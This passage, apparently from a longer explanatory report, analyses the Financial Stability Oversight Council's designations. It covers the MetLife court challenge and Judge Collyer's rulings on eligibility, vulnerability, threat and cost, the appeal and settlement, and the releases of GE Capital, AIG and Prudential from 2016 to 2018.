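The Council's first designations have lasted longest, though they attracted much less attention than its later ones. In July 2012 it designated eight "financial market utilities" under a separate part of the Dodd-Frank Act, Title VIII, as its release *Financial Stability Oversight Council Makes First Nonbank Financial Company Designations* mentions. These organisations run the systems that other firms use to pay one another and complete trades. They include the Clearing House Payments Company, which handles large payments between banks; the Depository Trust Company, which keeps track of who owns most US securities; and clearing houses such as the Options Clearing Corporation, which stand between buyers and sellers and complete the trade if one side defaults. All eight are still designated.

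The case for designating clearing houses was easier to make than the case for the insurers. The Council could rely almost entirely on the critical service channel, which hardly mattered for the insurers, and did not need to argue that customers would panic or bond prices would fall. If the main clearing house for a market stops working, trading in that market may stop the same day, and no rival has the members, money and systems to replace it at once. The dispute over whether the Council must show that failure is likely also matters less here, because even people who think a failure very unlikely tend to agree that it would be disastrous.

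Designation also changed less for the utilities than for the insurers, which gained a new supervisor with a background in banking. The SEC, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Federal Reserve already oversaw the utilities, and largely kept their roles under stricter standards.

Designation also benefited the utilities, because Title VIII allows the Federal Reserve to give them accounts and payment services, and to lend to them in unusual and exigent circumstances. MetLife received no such benefits, and the Council said the company's designation brought no new access to government money.

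The utilities also could not easily escape designation by shrinking. GE Capital could sell its loan books and still leave its parent with a business, but a clearing house is useful because nearly everyone in its market uses it. The Dodd-Frank Act made clearing houses more important by requiring many swaps to pass through them. Title VIII also does not require the yearly review that the Council must give a designated nonbank, so the Council's members did not have to vote each year on whether to keep the eight designations.

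## MetLife's court challenge, 2015 to 2018

MetLife sued the Council on 13 January 2015 in the federal district court in Washington, DC, a trial court where a single judge normally decides a case and the loser can appeal. None of the other three designated firms went to court. Paul, Weiss' *Resistance Is Not Always Futile* (2016), a law firm's analysis of the case, quotes press reports from that month in which commentators called the suit an uphill battle.

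Both sides asked the judge, Rosemary Collyer, to decide the case without a trial, on the evidence the Council had when it voted. They filed about 3,000 pages of excerpts. Collyer heard argument on 10 February 2016 and rescinded the designation on 30 March. She sealed her opinion for a week so that the two sides could ask for redactions, but neither wanted any, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife 'Fatally Flawed;' Government Vows Appeal* (2016). MetLife's shares rose 5.3 percent on the day of the ruling.

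In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Collyer (2016) rejected MetLife's claim that it was ineligible for designation. But she ruled for the company on its vulnerability, the threat it posed and the cost of designating it.

### Eligibility

MetLife argued that the Council had no power to designate it. A firm is eligible only if financial activities account for at least 85 percent of its revenues or its assets. The Dodd-Frank Act takes its list of financial activities from an older banking statute, and that list covers providing insurance "in any State" and certain investments that insurers make "in accordance with relevant State law". MetLife read those phrases as limiting the list to business inside the United States. More than 30 percent of its assets and more than 25 percent of its revenues were foreign, so on its reading it fell below 85 percent on both measures.

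The Council replied by citing MetLife's own history. In 2000, when the company sought the Federal Reserve's permission to operate as a financial holding company, its lawyers certified that the vast majority of its subsidiaries did financial business, including a life insurer in Uruguay and an insurance agency in Indonesia. In 2010 the Federal Reserve approved MetLife's purchase of American Life Insurance Company and found that all of American Life's activities were financial, though it earned only 2 percent of its revenues in the United States.

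Collyer sided with the Council. By then MetLife had conceded that American Life's foreign investments complied with Delaware law, and was instead arguing that MetLife held them for strategic reasons and managed them too closely for them to count. She held that the company had forfeited those arguments by not making them to the Council, and that they were wrong in any case. She added that under the asset version of the test, assets need only be "related to" financial activities, and that an insurer's foreign insurance companies are plainly related to its insurance business at home.

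The eligibility ruling follows the statute's wording closely, and later debate hardly addressed it. It makes the 85 percent test easier to meet than it sounds, because almost anything a large insurer or lender owns relates in some way to its financial business. Paul, Weiss considered the ruling the Council's one good result, since a loss on eligibility could have endangered its other designations.

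### Vulnerability

The Council wrote in its 2012 guidance that three of its six categories (leverage, liquidity risk, and existing regulatory scrutiny) "seek to assess the vulnerability" of a firm to financial distress. MetLife argued that this committed the Council to assessing how vulnerable MetLife was to distress before asking how much harm its distress would do. The Council had instead assumed the distress and assessed only its consequences.

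The Council answered that it had used those three categories to judge how much harm MetLife's distress would do, since heavy borrowing, for example, makes a failure more harmful as well as more likely. It added that neither the Act nor the guidance required it to estimate how likely that distress was.

In its MetLife decision, the Council wrote that all six categories served to assess "the potential effects" of distress, which Collyer called "undeniably inconsistent" with the guidance. She also rejected the Council's distinction between vulnerability and likelihood, because the guidance described highly leveraged, illiquid and lightly supervised firms as "more likely to be more vulnerable".

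The Supreme Court held in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) that an agency may change its policy without proving the new one better than the old, as long as it shows that it knows it is changing course and gives good reasons. The Council could not use this rule because it insisted throughout that it had changed nothing. At the hearing its lawyer argued as a fallback that the Council had explained any change, citing a passage in which it said MetLife's approach would set an "unduly high and falsely precise" threshold. Collyer found that the Council was responding there to a separate argument about the statute and had not acknowledged a change.

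She faulted the Council for departing from its own guidance after MetLife had relied on it for years in preparing its submissions. She did not hold that the Act itself requires an assessment of likelihood. In a footnote she accepted that the Council has authority to interpret the statute, and according to Paul, Weiss she had spoken favourably of the Council's reading at the hearing.

That reasoning is strong on the change of position but weaker on likelihood. The phrase "more likely to be more vulnerable" means only that firms with certain features tend to be more fragile. The Council could have judged MetLife's vulnerability without a numerical forecast, just as an engineer can call a bridge weak without estimating the probability that it will collapse. The Council examined the company's leverage, liquidity and supervision at length, but never drew a conclusion from them about how prone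 MetLife was to trouble. The omission may well have mattered, since MetLife's leverage was far below the Council's own screening threshold.

Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew, who chaired the Council, objected to waiting for signs of weakness. "It is FSOC's duty to address the risks associated with very low probability events," he said in a statement reported by American Banker. He pointed out that before the crisis, people would have considered the failure of AIG or Lehman Brothers highly unlikely. Dennis Kelleher, who ran Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, said that under the judge's standard regulators could not have designated Bear Stearns or Lehman in 2007.

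Kelleher's claim doesn't fit the guidance the judge was enforcing. That guidance treated heavy leverage as a sign of vulnerability, and both firms would have exceeded the Council's leverage threshold. AIG is a harder case because its trouble began outside its ordinary insurance business, although its supervision was also weak. Lew's point would have more force against a rule that distress must be probable before the Council acts, but Collyer imposed no such rule. If the Council thought vulnerability was irrelevant, it could have amended its guidance, explained why, and then designated MetLife.

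Hal Scott, a Harvard law professor, made much the same reply when he defended the ruling in The Washington Times (2016). He argued that the Council had imposed the requirement on itself, and that if agencies could disregard their own rules, nobody could predict what they would do.

Collyer's ruling did not go as far as some of MetLife's supporters wanted. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, argued in a friend-of-the-court brief that the statutory factors themselves require the Council to consider first whether distress is a real possibility. In testimony to Congress in November 2015, the law professor Jonathan Macey (2015) argued that risk by definition involves probability. He cited the Federal Reserve's 1997 framework for supervising large institutions, under which examiners were to consider how likely an adverse event was as well as its impact.

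Assessing how likely a firm is to fall into distress is good risk analysis, but the argument that section 113 requires it is less convincing. Congress wrote that distress at a firm "could pose a threat", which takes the distress as given and treats only the threat as uncertain. Some of the section's eleven factors bear on whether a firm will get into trouble, but they also bear on how much harm the trouble would do. No court has settled whether the section requires the Council to assess the likelihood of distress.

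### The threat to the economy

MetLife also relied on the Council's 2012 definition of a threat to financial stability, which required that there "would be" an impairment severe enough to inflict significant damage on the broader economy. MetLife argued that because the Council had never estimated anyone's losses, it could not know whether the company's distress would cause that much damage.

The dispute was largely about the gross figures in the Council's published reasons. MetLife wanted the Council to subtract $48.7 billion for collateral, which is property that a creditor can keep if the borrower fails to pay. The Council replied that creditors would sell the collateral, pushing down the prices of similar assets and hurting other owners. By this reasoning, collateral reduced the danger through the exposure channel only by increasing it through the asset liquidation channel. The Council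 also wrote that its figures were not estimates of expected losses.

A creditor's gross exposure to a firm can be much larger than its loss if the firm fails. Suppose an insurer owes a bank $10 billion, and the bank holds $6 billion of good collateral and would recover 70 cents on each remaining dollar. The bank's gross exposure is $10 billion, but if the insurer failed it would lose 30 percent of $4 billion, or $1.2 billion. A bank with $100 billion of capital could easily absorb that loss, but one with $2 billion might not survive.

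Collyer wrote that the Council had "hardly adhered to any standard". She listed more than a dozen places where it had said only that MetLife's creditors, such as the holders of its $30.6 billion of securities backed by funding agreements, "could sustain losses" or "could suffer losses", without giving amounts. She wrote that a "summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction" and that the Council had simply assumed the losses would be bad enough to damage the economy.

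Judge Rosemary Collyer also found the Council's treatment of collateral illogical. If collateral shifted the danger from exposure to asset liquidation, the Council should have relied on liquidation and reduced its claims about exposure. Instead, it argued both without weakening or measuring either. She added that a count of MetLife's connections might suit the activities ground for designation, under which a firm's interconnectedness can itself be the threat. The Council had used only the distress ground, which requires a causal link from the firm's trouble to severe damage.

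Judge Collyer was right about collateral, and the Council never gave a good answer. Her broader statement that it had not projected losses or identified who would suffer them goes too far. The Council's estimate for money market funds, and its comparison of MetLife's bond holdings with daily trading, were partial predictions about who would be hurt and how much MetLife might have to sell. However, the Council did not estimate how far prices would fall, or how the losses would lead banks and investors to cut back lending.

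The Council's supporters object to Collyer's use of "would" where Congress wrote "could." Congress asked whether distress "could" pose a threat, and the supporters argued that it chose this generous standard because nobody can prove in advance how a panic would spread. Collyer wrote that she could not affirm a finding that MetLife's distress "would" cause severe impairment. The "would" came from the Council's own guidance, which used it to define a threat. The Council had to find only that such a threat could arise. Read together, the statute and the guidance seem to require a realistic possibility of severe damage, while Collyer's sentence suggests something closer to an expectation of it.

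Paul, Weiss raised a related problem in an analysis co-written by a lawyer who had worked on the case at Treasury. Judges normally defer to an agency's expert predictions. Collyer avoided most of that question by treating the weakness of the predictions as a breach of the guidance, which let her deal with them in a few pages. If she had reviewed the predictions on their merits, she would probably have had to work through both sides' extensive analysis and the case law on deference. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a liberal legal group that filed a brief for the Council, argued that she had substituted her own judgment for the Council's.

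Kelleher's complaint that the judge wanted the Council to "have a crystal ball" overstates what it would have taken to satisfy the court. The Council could have set out a few scenarios, with stated assumptions about how many customers withdraw and how far bond prices fall, and compared the resulting losses with the capital of the firms that would bear them. MetLife had faulted the Council for not using methods like those of bank stress tests. But the ruling doesn't indicate how much precision would have been enough, and a cautious Council lawyer would have had trouble advising on that.

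MetLife had offered its own calculations, which it said showed that each of the biggest banks could survive losing everything it had at stake with the company. Better Markets replied in *FSOC's Decision Designating MetLife Systemically Significant Was Correct* that MetLife had paid for the studies, that one of them was ten pages long, and that the people who wrote them had less information than the Council. Collyer did not say who was right. Even if the banks would have survived, that would not have settled the matter, because the Council was also worried about money market funds and falling bond prices.

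### Cost

The Council had refused on principle to consider what designation would cost MetLife. MetLife told the court that designation would cost it billions of dollars and force it to raise prices and leave some markets, and that it made no sense to protect the financial system by weakening one of its large companies.

The Council mainly replied that Congress had not asked for cost-benefit analysis in section 113, although it had for other parts of the Act, such as consumer protection rules. The section's list of factors ends with "any other risk-related factors that the Council deems appropriate", but the Council argued that the cost to a firm is irrelevant to whether the firm's distress could threaten financial stability. It relied on *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), in which the Supreme Court refused to read a duty to consider cost into a provision about air quality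 and public health.

Collyer relied on a newer case, *Michigan v. Environmental Protection Agency*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2015, after both sides in the MetLife case had filed their main briefs. The law at issue let the agency regulate power plants if regulation was "appropriate and necessary". The agency had estimated costs of $9.6 billion a year but treated cost as irrelevant to the decision whether to regulate. The Court ruled against the agency, holding that "appropriate" is a broad word that normally takes in all the relevant considerations, and that no regulation is appropriate if it does significantly more harm than good. It also rejected the argument that Congress makes cost irrelevant in one provision by mentioning it in others.

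From this Collyer reasoned in two steps:

- The word "appropriate" also appears in the last item of the Dodd-Frank list, so the Council had to consider cost if cost was "risk-related".
- Cost was risk-related because the Council's own guidance treated a firm's vulnerability as one of the risks to assess, and MetLife had argued that billions in new costs could make it more vulnerable. The Council had never answered that argument.

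The Council also argued that any consideration of cost should wait until the Federal Reserve had written its standards. Collyer noted that the Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument in *Michigan*. The Council had previously said that cost didn't matter, not that it would consider cost later.

This is the least secure part of the opinion. In the power plant law, "appropriate" was part of the test for whether to regulate at all. In section 113 it describes extra factors that the Council may add to a list, and the word "deems" leaves that choice to the Council. Collyer addressed "risk-related" but not "deems". The actual test in section 113 is whether distress could threaten financial stability, which resembles the public health wording in *Whitman* at least as much as it does "appropriate and necessary". Better Markets (2015) argued in its brief that neither Dodd-Frank nor the general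 law on agencies requires this kind of economic analysis. According to the Center for Financial Stability's *Treasury Secretary Defends FSOC's Designation of MetLife*, Lew maintained that Congress had left out a formal cost-benefit analysis "for good reasons", because it would hinder efforts to prevent the next crisis.

The claim that the cost of designation would have made MetLife more vulnerable is also open to doubt. Much of that cost would have been extra capital, which is meant to make a firm less likely to fail. After the ruling, an analyst at the investment bank Piper Jaffray estimated that MetLife might free $2.5 billion or more to return to shareholders, Insurance Journal reported. Keeping that money in the company was a cost to shareholders but would have helped protect policyholders and creditors. Other costs, such as lost business or more expensive compliance, could still have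 weakened the company, but the Council had not addressed the question, so Collyer had no reasoning to review.

A practical objection troubled even some neutral readers. Since the Federal Reserve had not yet written its standards for insurers, the Constitutional Accountability Center argued, weighing cost at that stage was close to impossible. Paul, Weiss added that firms change in response to regulation. In January 2016 MetLife had announced a plan to separate its US retail business, partly to avoid the capital costs of designation there. If a firm breaks itself up to escape the rules, that might count as a cost of designation or as its main benefit. (MetLife kept the plan after it won, and its chief executive said the strategic reasons remained.)

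These arguments justify not demanding a precise estimate, but they are weaker reasons for refusing to consider cost at all. MetLife had submitted evidence on how higher capital requirements would affect its customers and shareholders. The Council could have discussed that evidence, given a range of costs, or explained why it thought the benefits exceeded the costs under any rules the Federal Reserve was likely to write.

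Defenders of the ruling disagreed about what it required. Scott said that the Council only had to consider whether designation would itself create risk for MetLife or the markets, not conduct a formal cost-benefit analysis. Dechert, the law firm that had represented the Chamber of Commerce in the case, concluded in *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC* that the Council would have to show that benefits outweigh costs. Scott's reading is closer to *Michigan*, in which the Supreme Court stopped short of requiring a formal analysis with a monetary value for every advantage and disadvantage. But Collyer wrote that it was impossible to know whether designation did more harm than good without considering cost, which implies some comparison of costs and benefits.

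Cornelius Hurley, a law professor at Boston University, told American Banker that the cost ruling mattered far more than the rest. The Council could repair the other faults by redoing its analysis of MetLife. But he thought that if it accepted a duty to weigh cost where Congress had not mentioned one, it would put many existing Dodd-Frank rules at risk.

### What the judge left undecided

Collyer did not decide whether MetLife was dangerous, because her task was to review the Council's reasons for designating it. In a later opinion in the same case, *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2018), she wrote that her 2016 decision had rested on procedural principles and not on the financial substance. Lew said the 2016 decision left one of the world's most interconnected financial companies under less oversight than before the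 crisis. He had a point on the facts, since the Federal Reserve had supervised the whole group in 2008 and no longer did, but he was criticizing the result of the decision and not her review of the Council's reasons.

Collyer also left two constitutional claims undecided. Courthouse News reported that MetLife had argued that the Council's procedure denied it due process and violated the separation of powers. The Washington Legal Foundation's *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2018) summarizes the due process argument the foundation made to the appeals court, that MetLife never had a meaningful hearing before the designation. According to Paul, Weiss, Collyer showed interest in both claims at the court hearing. Courts generally avoid constitutional questions when they can decide a case on narrower grounds, and she had three such grounds.

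The judge also did not rule on whether the Council could designate an insurer before the Federal Reserve had written any standards for insurers. MetLife had argued that doing so was arbitrary in itself. Her ruling on cost is related to this problem, but the Council could still have faced the objection even if it had considered cost.

Much of the evidence remains secret. Better Markets joined the case to ask for its release, and Collyer refused, reading Dodd-Frank's confidentiality clause as an absolute bar. The D.C. Circuit (2017), in its only full opinion in the litigation, held that she had to weigh the public's interest against the arguments for secrecy. She did so in September 2018 and refused again. By then the parties had released large parts of the file, and most of the Council's full decision was public, but about 2,300 pages were still entirely sealed. Outsiders can therefore follow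 the legal argument well but can only partly check the Council's financial analysis.

### The appeal and the settlement

The government appealed to the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit on 8 April 2016. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's list of filings includes a joint brief supporting the Council from Ben Bernanke and Paul Volcker, both former chairmen of the Federal Reserve. Groups of law professors also filed briefs supporting the Council, while the Cato Institute, the Chamber and another group of academics backed MetLife.

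Three judges heard the appeal on 24 October 2016, two weeks before the presidential election. They had not ruled when Donald Trump took office in January 2017 and his appointees began to replace the officials who had brought the appeal. MetLife asked the court to wait for the new Treasury Secretary, Steven Mnuchin, to finish a report on the designation process. The government asked the court to wait only another thirty days. Better Markets tried to argue that the Justice Department should no longer represent the Council, according to the D.C. Circuit's order in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2017). On 2 August 2017 the court granted MetLife's request and suspended the case indefinitely.

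In Mnuchin's report that November, the Treasury recommended that the Council assess the likelihood of a firm's distress and designate a firm only if the expected benefits exceeded the costs. The government had now adopted as policy much of what it was still formally opposing in court.

On 18 January 2018 the two sides jointly asked the court to dismiss the appeal "with prejudice", meaning the Council could not bring it again. The court did so five days later. Mnuchin said that a majority of the Council's voting members had recommended the settlement, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Secretary Mnuchin Statement on the MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*. Under the Act, the Council needs two-thirds of its members to withdraw a designation, but the government made the loss of this one permanent by abandoning its appeal on the recommendation of a simple majority.

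The settlement's one condition was that MetLife join the Council in asking Collyer to vacate, or cancel, only the part of her opinion about cost (MetLife, 2018). The request looks odd because the Treasury had just recommended cost-benefit analysis. The most likely explanation is that an administration can favour such analysis as policy without wanting a court to require it of the Council and, by extension, other agencies. Meghan Milloy of the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, regretted the deal in *MetLife case results in a good outcome, but a bad precedent* (Washington Examiner, 2018) and assumed that the cost ruling was gone.

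Collyer denied the joint motion, and her 2018 opinion on the sealed records cites the order denying it. Her entire 2016 opinion therefore still stands, including the part on cost.

### What the ruling binds

A district court's decision binds only the parties to the case. Other judges, even in the same courthouse, may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it, and Collyer herself could have ruled differently in another firm's case. A D.C. Circuit decision would have bound every federal district judge in Washington, where any designated firm can choose to sue. The parties settled before the D.C. Circuit ruled on Collyer's findings on vulnerability, threat and cost.

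The Council's loss to MetLife also does not stop it from making the same arguments against another firm. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Mendoza* (1984) that private parties generally cannot use the federal government's loss to someone else to keep it from arguing an issue again. MetLife itself has a final judgment, so if the Council tried to designate it again with the same reasoning under the same guidance, the company could argue that a court had already decided the matter. But the judgment does not prevent the Council from opening a new review of MetLife with fresh evidence and a better explanation.

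The opinion's rulings on vulnerability and threat depend on the wording of the 2012 guidance, which the Council has since rewritten. The principle behind them does not depend on Collyer's opinion, because it comes from *Fox Television*, a Supreme Court decision that binds every lower court. Any agency that publishes a test and then ignores it without saying so risks losing in court in the same way.

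The cost ruling reaches further in theory, since it rests on the statute and on *Michigan*. But it also relies on the guidance, because Collyer used the promise to assess vulnerability to show that cost was "risk-related". A Council that disclaimed any interest in vulnerability could argue that this connection no longer held. However, the Council had asked for deference to its own reading of the Act under the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court abolished in 2024. A judge deciding the question now would have to interpret "risk-related" independently.

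The ruling most clearly affected the Council's policy. In 2019 the Council voluntarily added a likelihood assessment and a cost-benefit analysis to its guidance, and a later Council was free to remove them. The Council has designated no nonbank financial company since MetLife, so no other judge has had to decide whether Collyer was right.

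## How GE Capital, AIG and Prudential were released, 2016 to 2018

MetLife ended its designation through the courts. The Council released the other three designated firms by vote after yearly reviews, GE Capital in June 2016, AIG in September 2017 and Prudential in October 2018. It released GE Capital almost entirely because the company had changed, while its decision to release Prudential mostly reflected changes in its own estimates.

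### GE Capital, June 2016

In April 2015 General Electric announced that it would sell most of GE Capital and keep only the parts that served its industrial customers, mainly aircraft leasing, energy projects and equipment finance. It had begun selling in 2013, and by early 2016 it had disposed of about $272 billion of assets. The largest piece was Synchrony, an $87 billion consumer lender that it turned into a separate public company. Staff of the Council's member agencies met GE Capital periodically from early 2015 to discuss how its plans would affect the risk it posed.

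The Financial Stability Oversight Council (2016) set out the results in its explanation of the release, using GE's figures:

| GE Capital | End of 2012 | End of 2015, adjusted for sales in early 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $549 billion | $265 billion | −52% |
| Short-term funding | $98 billion | $14 billion | −86% |
| Commercial paper | $43 billion | $5 billion | −88% |
| Loans and leases | $277 billion | $72 billion | −74% |
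| Highly liquid assets | $57 billion | $77 billion | +35% |

These changes addressed each concern behind the 2013 designation. GE Capital had been the largest US issuer of commercial paper, which is unsecured debt lasting weeks or months, and money market funds had held much of it. By the end of 2015 they held none, so GE Capital's distress could no longer push a fund's share price below a dollar. Its liquid assets now exceeded its short-term funding and the long-term debt due within a year combined, so it was much less likely to have to sell loans quickly. It had also stopped lending to US consumers and small businesses, so its failure would no longer deprive them of a lender.

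Some of the risk had moved to the parent company. General Electric took over or guaranteed nearly all of GE Capital's borrowing, and a single $42 billion credit line from the parent replaced lines from 54 financial institutions. The parent had its own credit lines with 44 institutions, so banks could still end up lending indirectly to a troubled GE Capital. The Council acknowledged this but judged the arrangement safer because GE Capital was now a smaller part of General Electric and less likely to endanger it.

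The Council voted unanimously, with one member recused, to rescind GE Capital's designation, according to Investment Executive's *GE Capital no longer a systemically important institution*. Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew said the decision showed that designation was "a two-way process", in a statement quoted in Lofchie's *FSOC Rescinds "Systemically Important" Designation of GE Capital*.

It is less clear that designation caused the sales. GE gave investors four reasons: the changed market for large finance companies that rely on wholesale funding, signs that some assets were worth more to other owners, good prices for the assets, and the benefit of tying GE Capital more closely to the industrial business. GE did not mention designation, although the first reason could easily include it. The Federal Reserve issued its order setting standards for GE Capital in July 2015, three months after GE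 announced the sales, so GE was at most reacting to rules it expected. The case is good evidence that a firm could earn its release by cutting risk, but weaker evidence that designation motivated GE to do so.

### AIG, September 2017

AIG had also shrunk, but by much less. Since 2013 it had cut its debt, derivatives, securities lending and total assets, and it had sold an aircraft leasing company and a mortgage insurer, according to the Financial Stability Oversight Council's explanation. In his published statement, Christopher Giancarlo, chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reported that AIG's net derivative liabilities had fallen from $4 billion to $2 billion, and its securities lending from $8.2 billion in 2012 to $2.4 billion in 2016. He also reported that the face value of credit default swaps written on AIG's own debt had dropped from $70 billion to $9.4 billion, well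 below the Council's $30 billion screening threshold.

But the designation had rested mainly on the danger of mass withdrawals by policyholders, which remained. The Council found that retail policyholders' exposure was roughly the same as in 2012 and called the resulting liquidity risk "material". However, it had changed its estimate of how many customers would leave. In 2013 it had reasoned that in severe distress people might withdraw regardless of surrender charges or tax penalties. In 2017 it reexamined those deterrents and how customers had behaved in past insurance failures, and concluded that AIG's forced sales might be "lower than previously contemplated".

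The timing of AIG's release gives some reason to suspect that the change of administration influenced the decision. The Council had reviewed AIG in 2014 and 2015 and kept the designation both times. On 1 November 2016, a week before the presidential election, AIG told the Council that it was not contesting its status. In July 2017, after a new Treasury Secretary had become the Council's chair, AIG asked to be released, and the Council released it on 29 September.

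The Council voted six to three to release AIG, as Dechert's *And Then There Was One* (2017) reported. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin and two Trump appointees voted for release, but so did Janet Yellen, whom President Obama had appointed to chair the Federal Reserve, and Roy Woodall, the Council's insurance expert, who had voted to designate AIG in 2013. Woodall thought AIG was about half its crisis-era size and no longer a threat, though some of its annuities still worried him and he wanted the Council to keep watching them. Mark McWatters of the National Credit Union Administration argued that the Council would not have designated AIG if its file had arrived under the name "Company X".

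The three dissenters gave different reasons, all of which the Financial Stability Oversight Council published:

- Martin Gruenberg of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation argued that AIG's assets had declined only marginally, that its life insurance and annuity business had grown, and that the failures of much smaller insurers in calmer times offered little guidance on how its customers would behave.
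- Richard Cordray of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau contrasted AIG with GE Capital, which had shrunk deliberately and extensively. AIG had mostly shrunk before 2013, because its business had blown up.
- Melvin Watt of the Federal Housing Finance Agency accepted that AIG no longer met the distress ground. His objection, much like the GAO's in 2014, was that the Council had never separately examined the activities ground, and so could not say that AIG met neither.

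Gruenberg's criticism is the strongest because it concerns the evidence the release most depended on. Watt's is legally tidy, but the Council had designated AIG only on the ground of distress, and it is odd to keep a firm under supervision on another ground that nobody has yet tried to establish.

*Deregulating AIG Was a Mistake* (Gelzinis 2017), written for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, conceded that AIG was much smaller and simpler than at the height of the crisis but argued that it still needed closer scrutiny.

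Watt and Cordray also thought the vote was invalid. The Act requires two-thirds of the voting members "then serving". Ten members held seats, and one was recused (by elimination, the SEC chair). If recused members counted, release needed seven votes and got only six, and AIG would have stayed under supervision. Mnuchin ruled that a recused member was not "then serving" on that matter, so six votes out of nine were enough, and he put his ruling to a vote that needed only a simple majority. McWatters said his own lawyers agreed with the ruling.

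No court has had to settle the point in AIG's case, and it is hard to see who would have sued. Section 113 gives the right to sue to the firm, and AIG had got what it wanted. Anyone else would have had to rely on general administrative law and show a concrete injury from the release, when the most likely harm was a share of the damage from some future crisis. The Council therefore faces a well-funded opponent in court when it designates a firm on weak reasoning, but usually faces none when it releases one on weak reasoning.

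### The Treasury changes the question

Keith Noreika, the acting Comptroller of the Currency, attacked designation itself in his AIG statement. He wrote that picking one company out of a competitive industry was political and unfair to rivals, and that "it is good we are getting out of that line of business". His view was close to becoming policy. President Trump had ordered a review of the Council's process in April 2017, and the Treasury published the resulting report that November.

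Besides likelihood assessments and cost-benefit tests, the Treasury wanted the Council to look at risky activities across an industry before considering individual firms. It called designation a "blunt instrument" and questioned whether naming firms was a sensible way to deal with threats. Under this approach, the Council could accept that a firm was dangerous and still decide not to designate it.

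The report also addressed complaints, including one from the American Action Forum, that neither the Act nor the Council explained what a designated company had to do to be released. GE Capital won release without such guidance by selling half of its business, but a firm considering smaller changes could not have known whether they would be enough.

The Treasury's proposals were only recommendations. The 2012 guidance remained in force for another two years, so the Council still had to decide Prudential's case under it.

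### Prudential, October 2018

Prudential submitted materials and met staff for its 2015 annual review, but the staff recommended keeping the designation and the Council kept it, according to a resolution of the Financial Stability Oversight Council. Prudential contested its status again in August 2016. That November, after the election, it asked the Council either to wait for the appeals court's ruling on MetLife, which never came, or to extend Prudential's deadline to sue. In November 2017, the month of the Treasury's report, Prudential asked the Council to resume the review.

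By then Prudential was larger than when the Council had designated it:

| Prudential | End of 2012 | End of 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $709 billion | $832 billion |
| Separate accounts | $253 billion | $307 billion |
| Repurchase agreements | $5.8 billion | $8.4 billion |
| Cash owed on securities lending | $3.9 billion | $4.4 billion |
| Long-term debt | $24.7 billion | $17.2 billion |
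| Equity | $39 billion | $54 billion |
| Assets to equity, without separate accounts | 11.6 to 1 | 9.7 to 1 |

Prudential would still have easily met the Council's Stage 1 criteria for further review. At the end of 2017 it had $6 billion in derivative liabilities, against a threshold of $3.5 billion, and about $33 billion in debt, including repurchase agreements and securities lending, against a threshold of $20 billion.

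The Financial Stability Oversight Council (2018) conceded that some aspects of Prudential's business had not changed materially, and that the company's fortunes tended to follow the stock market, so trouble at Prudential might coincide with trouble elsewhere. But it noted that Prudential had less leverage and more assets it could sell easily, and that large banks were less exposed to it. New Jersey's insurance department had also become the supervisor of the whole group in February 2015, with powers to examine affiliates and to require measures against risks to the group's insurers. In the Council's model of forced selling, which ranks large financial firms by how much their sales would hurt others, Prudential had fallen from 9th to 11th for a loss of asset value and from 13th to 16th for a loss of equity.

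These changes were real but modest. Part of the fall in leverage could also easily reverse, because about $7 billion of the $15 billion rise in equity was "accumulated other comprehensive income", which for an insurer is largely gains on bonds it has not sold. Those gains shrink when interest rates rise. Also, New Jersey had already taken on its new role when the Council voted to keep the designation later in 2015.

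#### How many customers would leave

The release depended more on a new estimate of withdrawals. In 2013 the Council had added up the cash value of every policy that customers could surrender immediately. It had also run a 30-day stress calculation adapted from A.M. Best, a credit rating agency that specialises in insurers. It had described past insurance failures but had not applied their withdrawal rates to Prudential. In 2018 it did, and it compared three sets of rates:

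- those at AIG in late 2008, when surrenders in its US retirement business ran at about twice the rate of a year earlier;
- those at insurers that failed in the early 1990s, including First Executive, whose customers withdrew annuities at a rate of about 20 percent a quarter and life policies at 9.5 percent;
- those in A.M. Best's model, which assumes that in one month customers surrender half of the fixed annuities and 15 percent of the life policies.

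The Council redacted Prudential's own figures, so this example uses an invented insurer to show how much the result depends on assumptions about customer withdrawals. Suppose customers could immediately withdraw $40 billion from annuities and $60 billion from life policies. If the Council counted all of that money, as it did in 2013, the insurer might have to find $100 billion. On A.M. Best's assumptions, it would need $29 billion in a month ($20 billion for annuities and $9 billion for life policies). At First Executive's withdrawal rates, it would need about $14 billion in a quarter.

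Woodall's 2013 dissent had already given good reasons to think the total was too high. The Council now gave more weight to the deterrents he had described and to others, such as the 10 percent tax penalty that annuity holders under 59½ generally pay on withdrawals.

The historical rates may be too low, mostly for reasons the Council itself gave. The government had rescued AIG, so its customers had less cause to run. The 1990s insurers were small, and the system around them was not in crisis. Executive Life, First Executive's main subsidiary, had $13 billion in assets and ranked 33rd among US life insurers. Regulators stopped the run on Executive Life by freezing withdrawals, but according to congressional auditors, their takeover of the company set off runs at two unrelated insurers. The Council described its figures as "potential outcomes" that gave context, not estimates of what Prudential's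 customers would do, but it still concluded from them that there was "not a significant risk" of forced sales disrupting markets.

The Council voted unanimously to release Prudential on 16 October 2018. The SEC chair, Jay Clayton, was recused, but this time another commissioner, Elad Roisman, voted in his place (Regulation Tomorrow, *The last SIFI falls*, 2018), so the dispute over the two-thirds majority did not recur. Gruenberg and Cordray had left the Council. Watt was still a member, and he voted for release because he believed Prudential would also pass the activities test. He repeated in *Views of the Director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency* (2018) that nobody had ever applied that test to the company.

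### Was Prudential's release lawful?

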